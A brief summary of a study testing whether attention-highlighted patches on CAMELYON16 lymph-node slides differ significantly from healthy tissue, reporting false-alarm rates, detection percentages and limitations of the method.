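In a simulation with a very strict attention threshold, the ordinary test produced far too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5 per cent. On lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 3.7 per cent of 297 highlighted patches on healthy slides and 57.0 per cent of 1,962 on tumour slides. A much stricter standard correction for multiple tests found one for only 11.7 per cent of the patches on tumour slides. The slides came from one hospital, the tumours were large, and the method assumes a simple model of the noise.

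A significant result is evidence that a patch differs from similar healthy tissue. It doesn't show that the patch affected the diagnosis, since a fold in the tissue could also look unusual.
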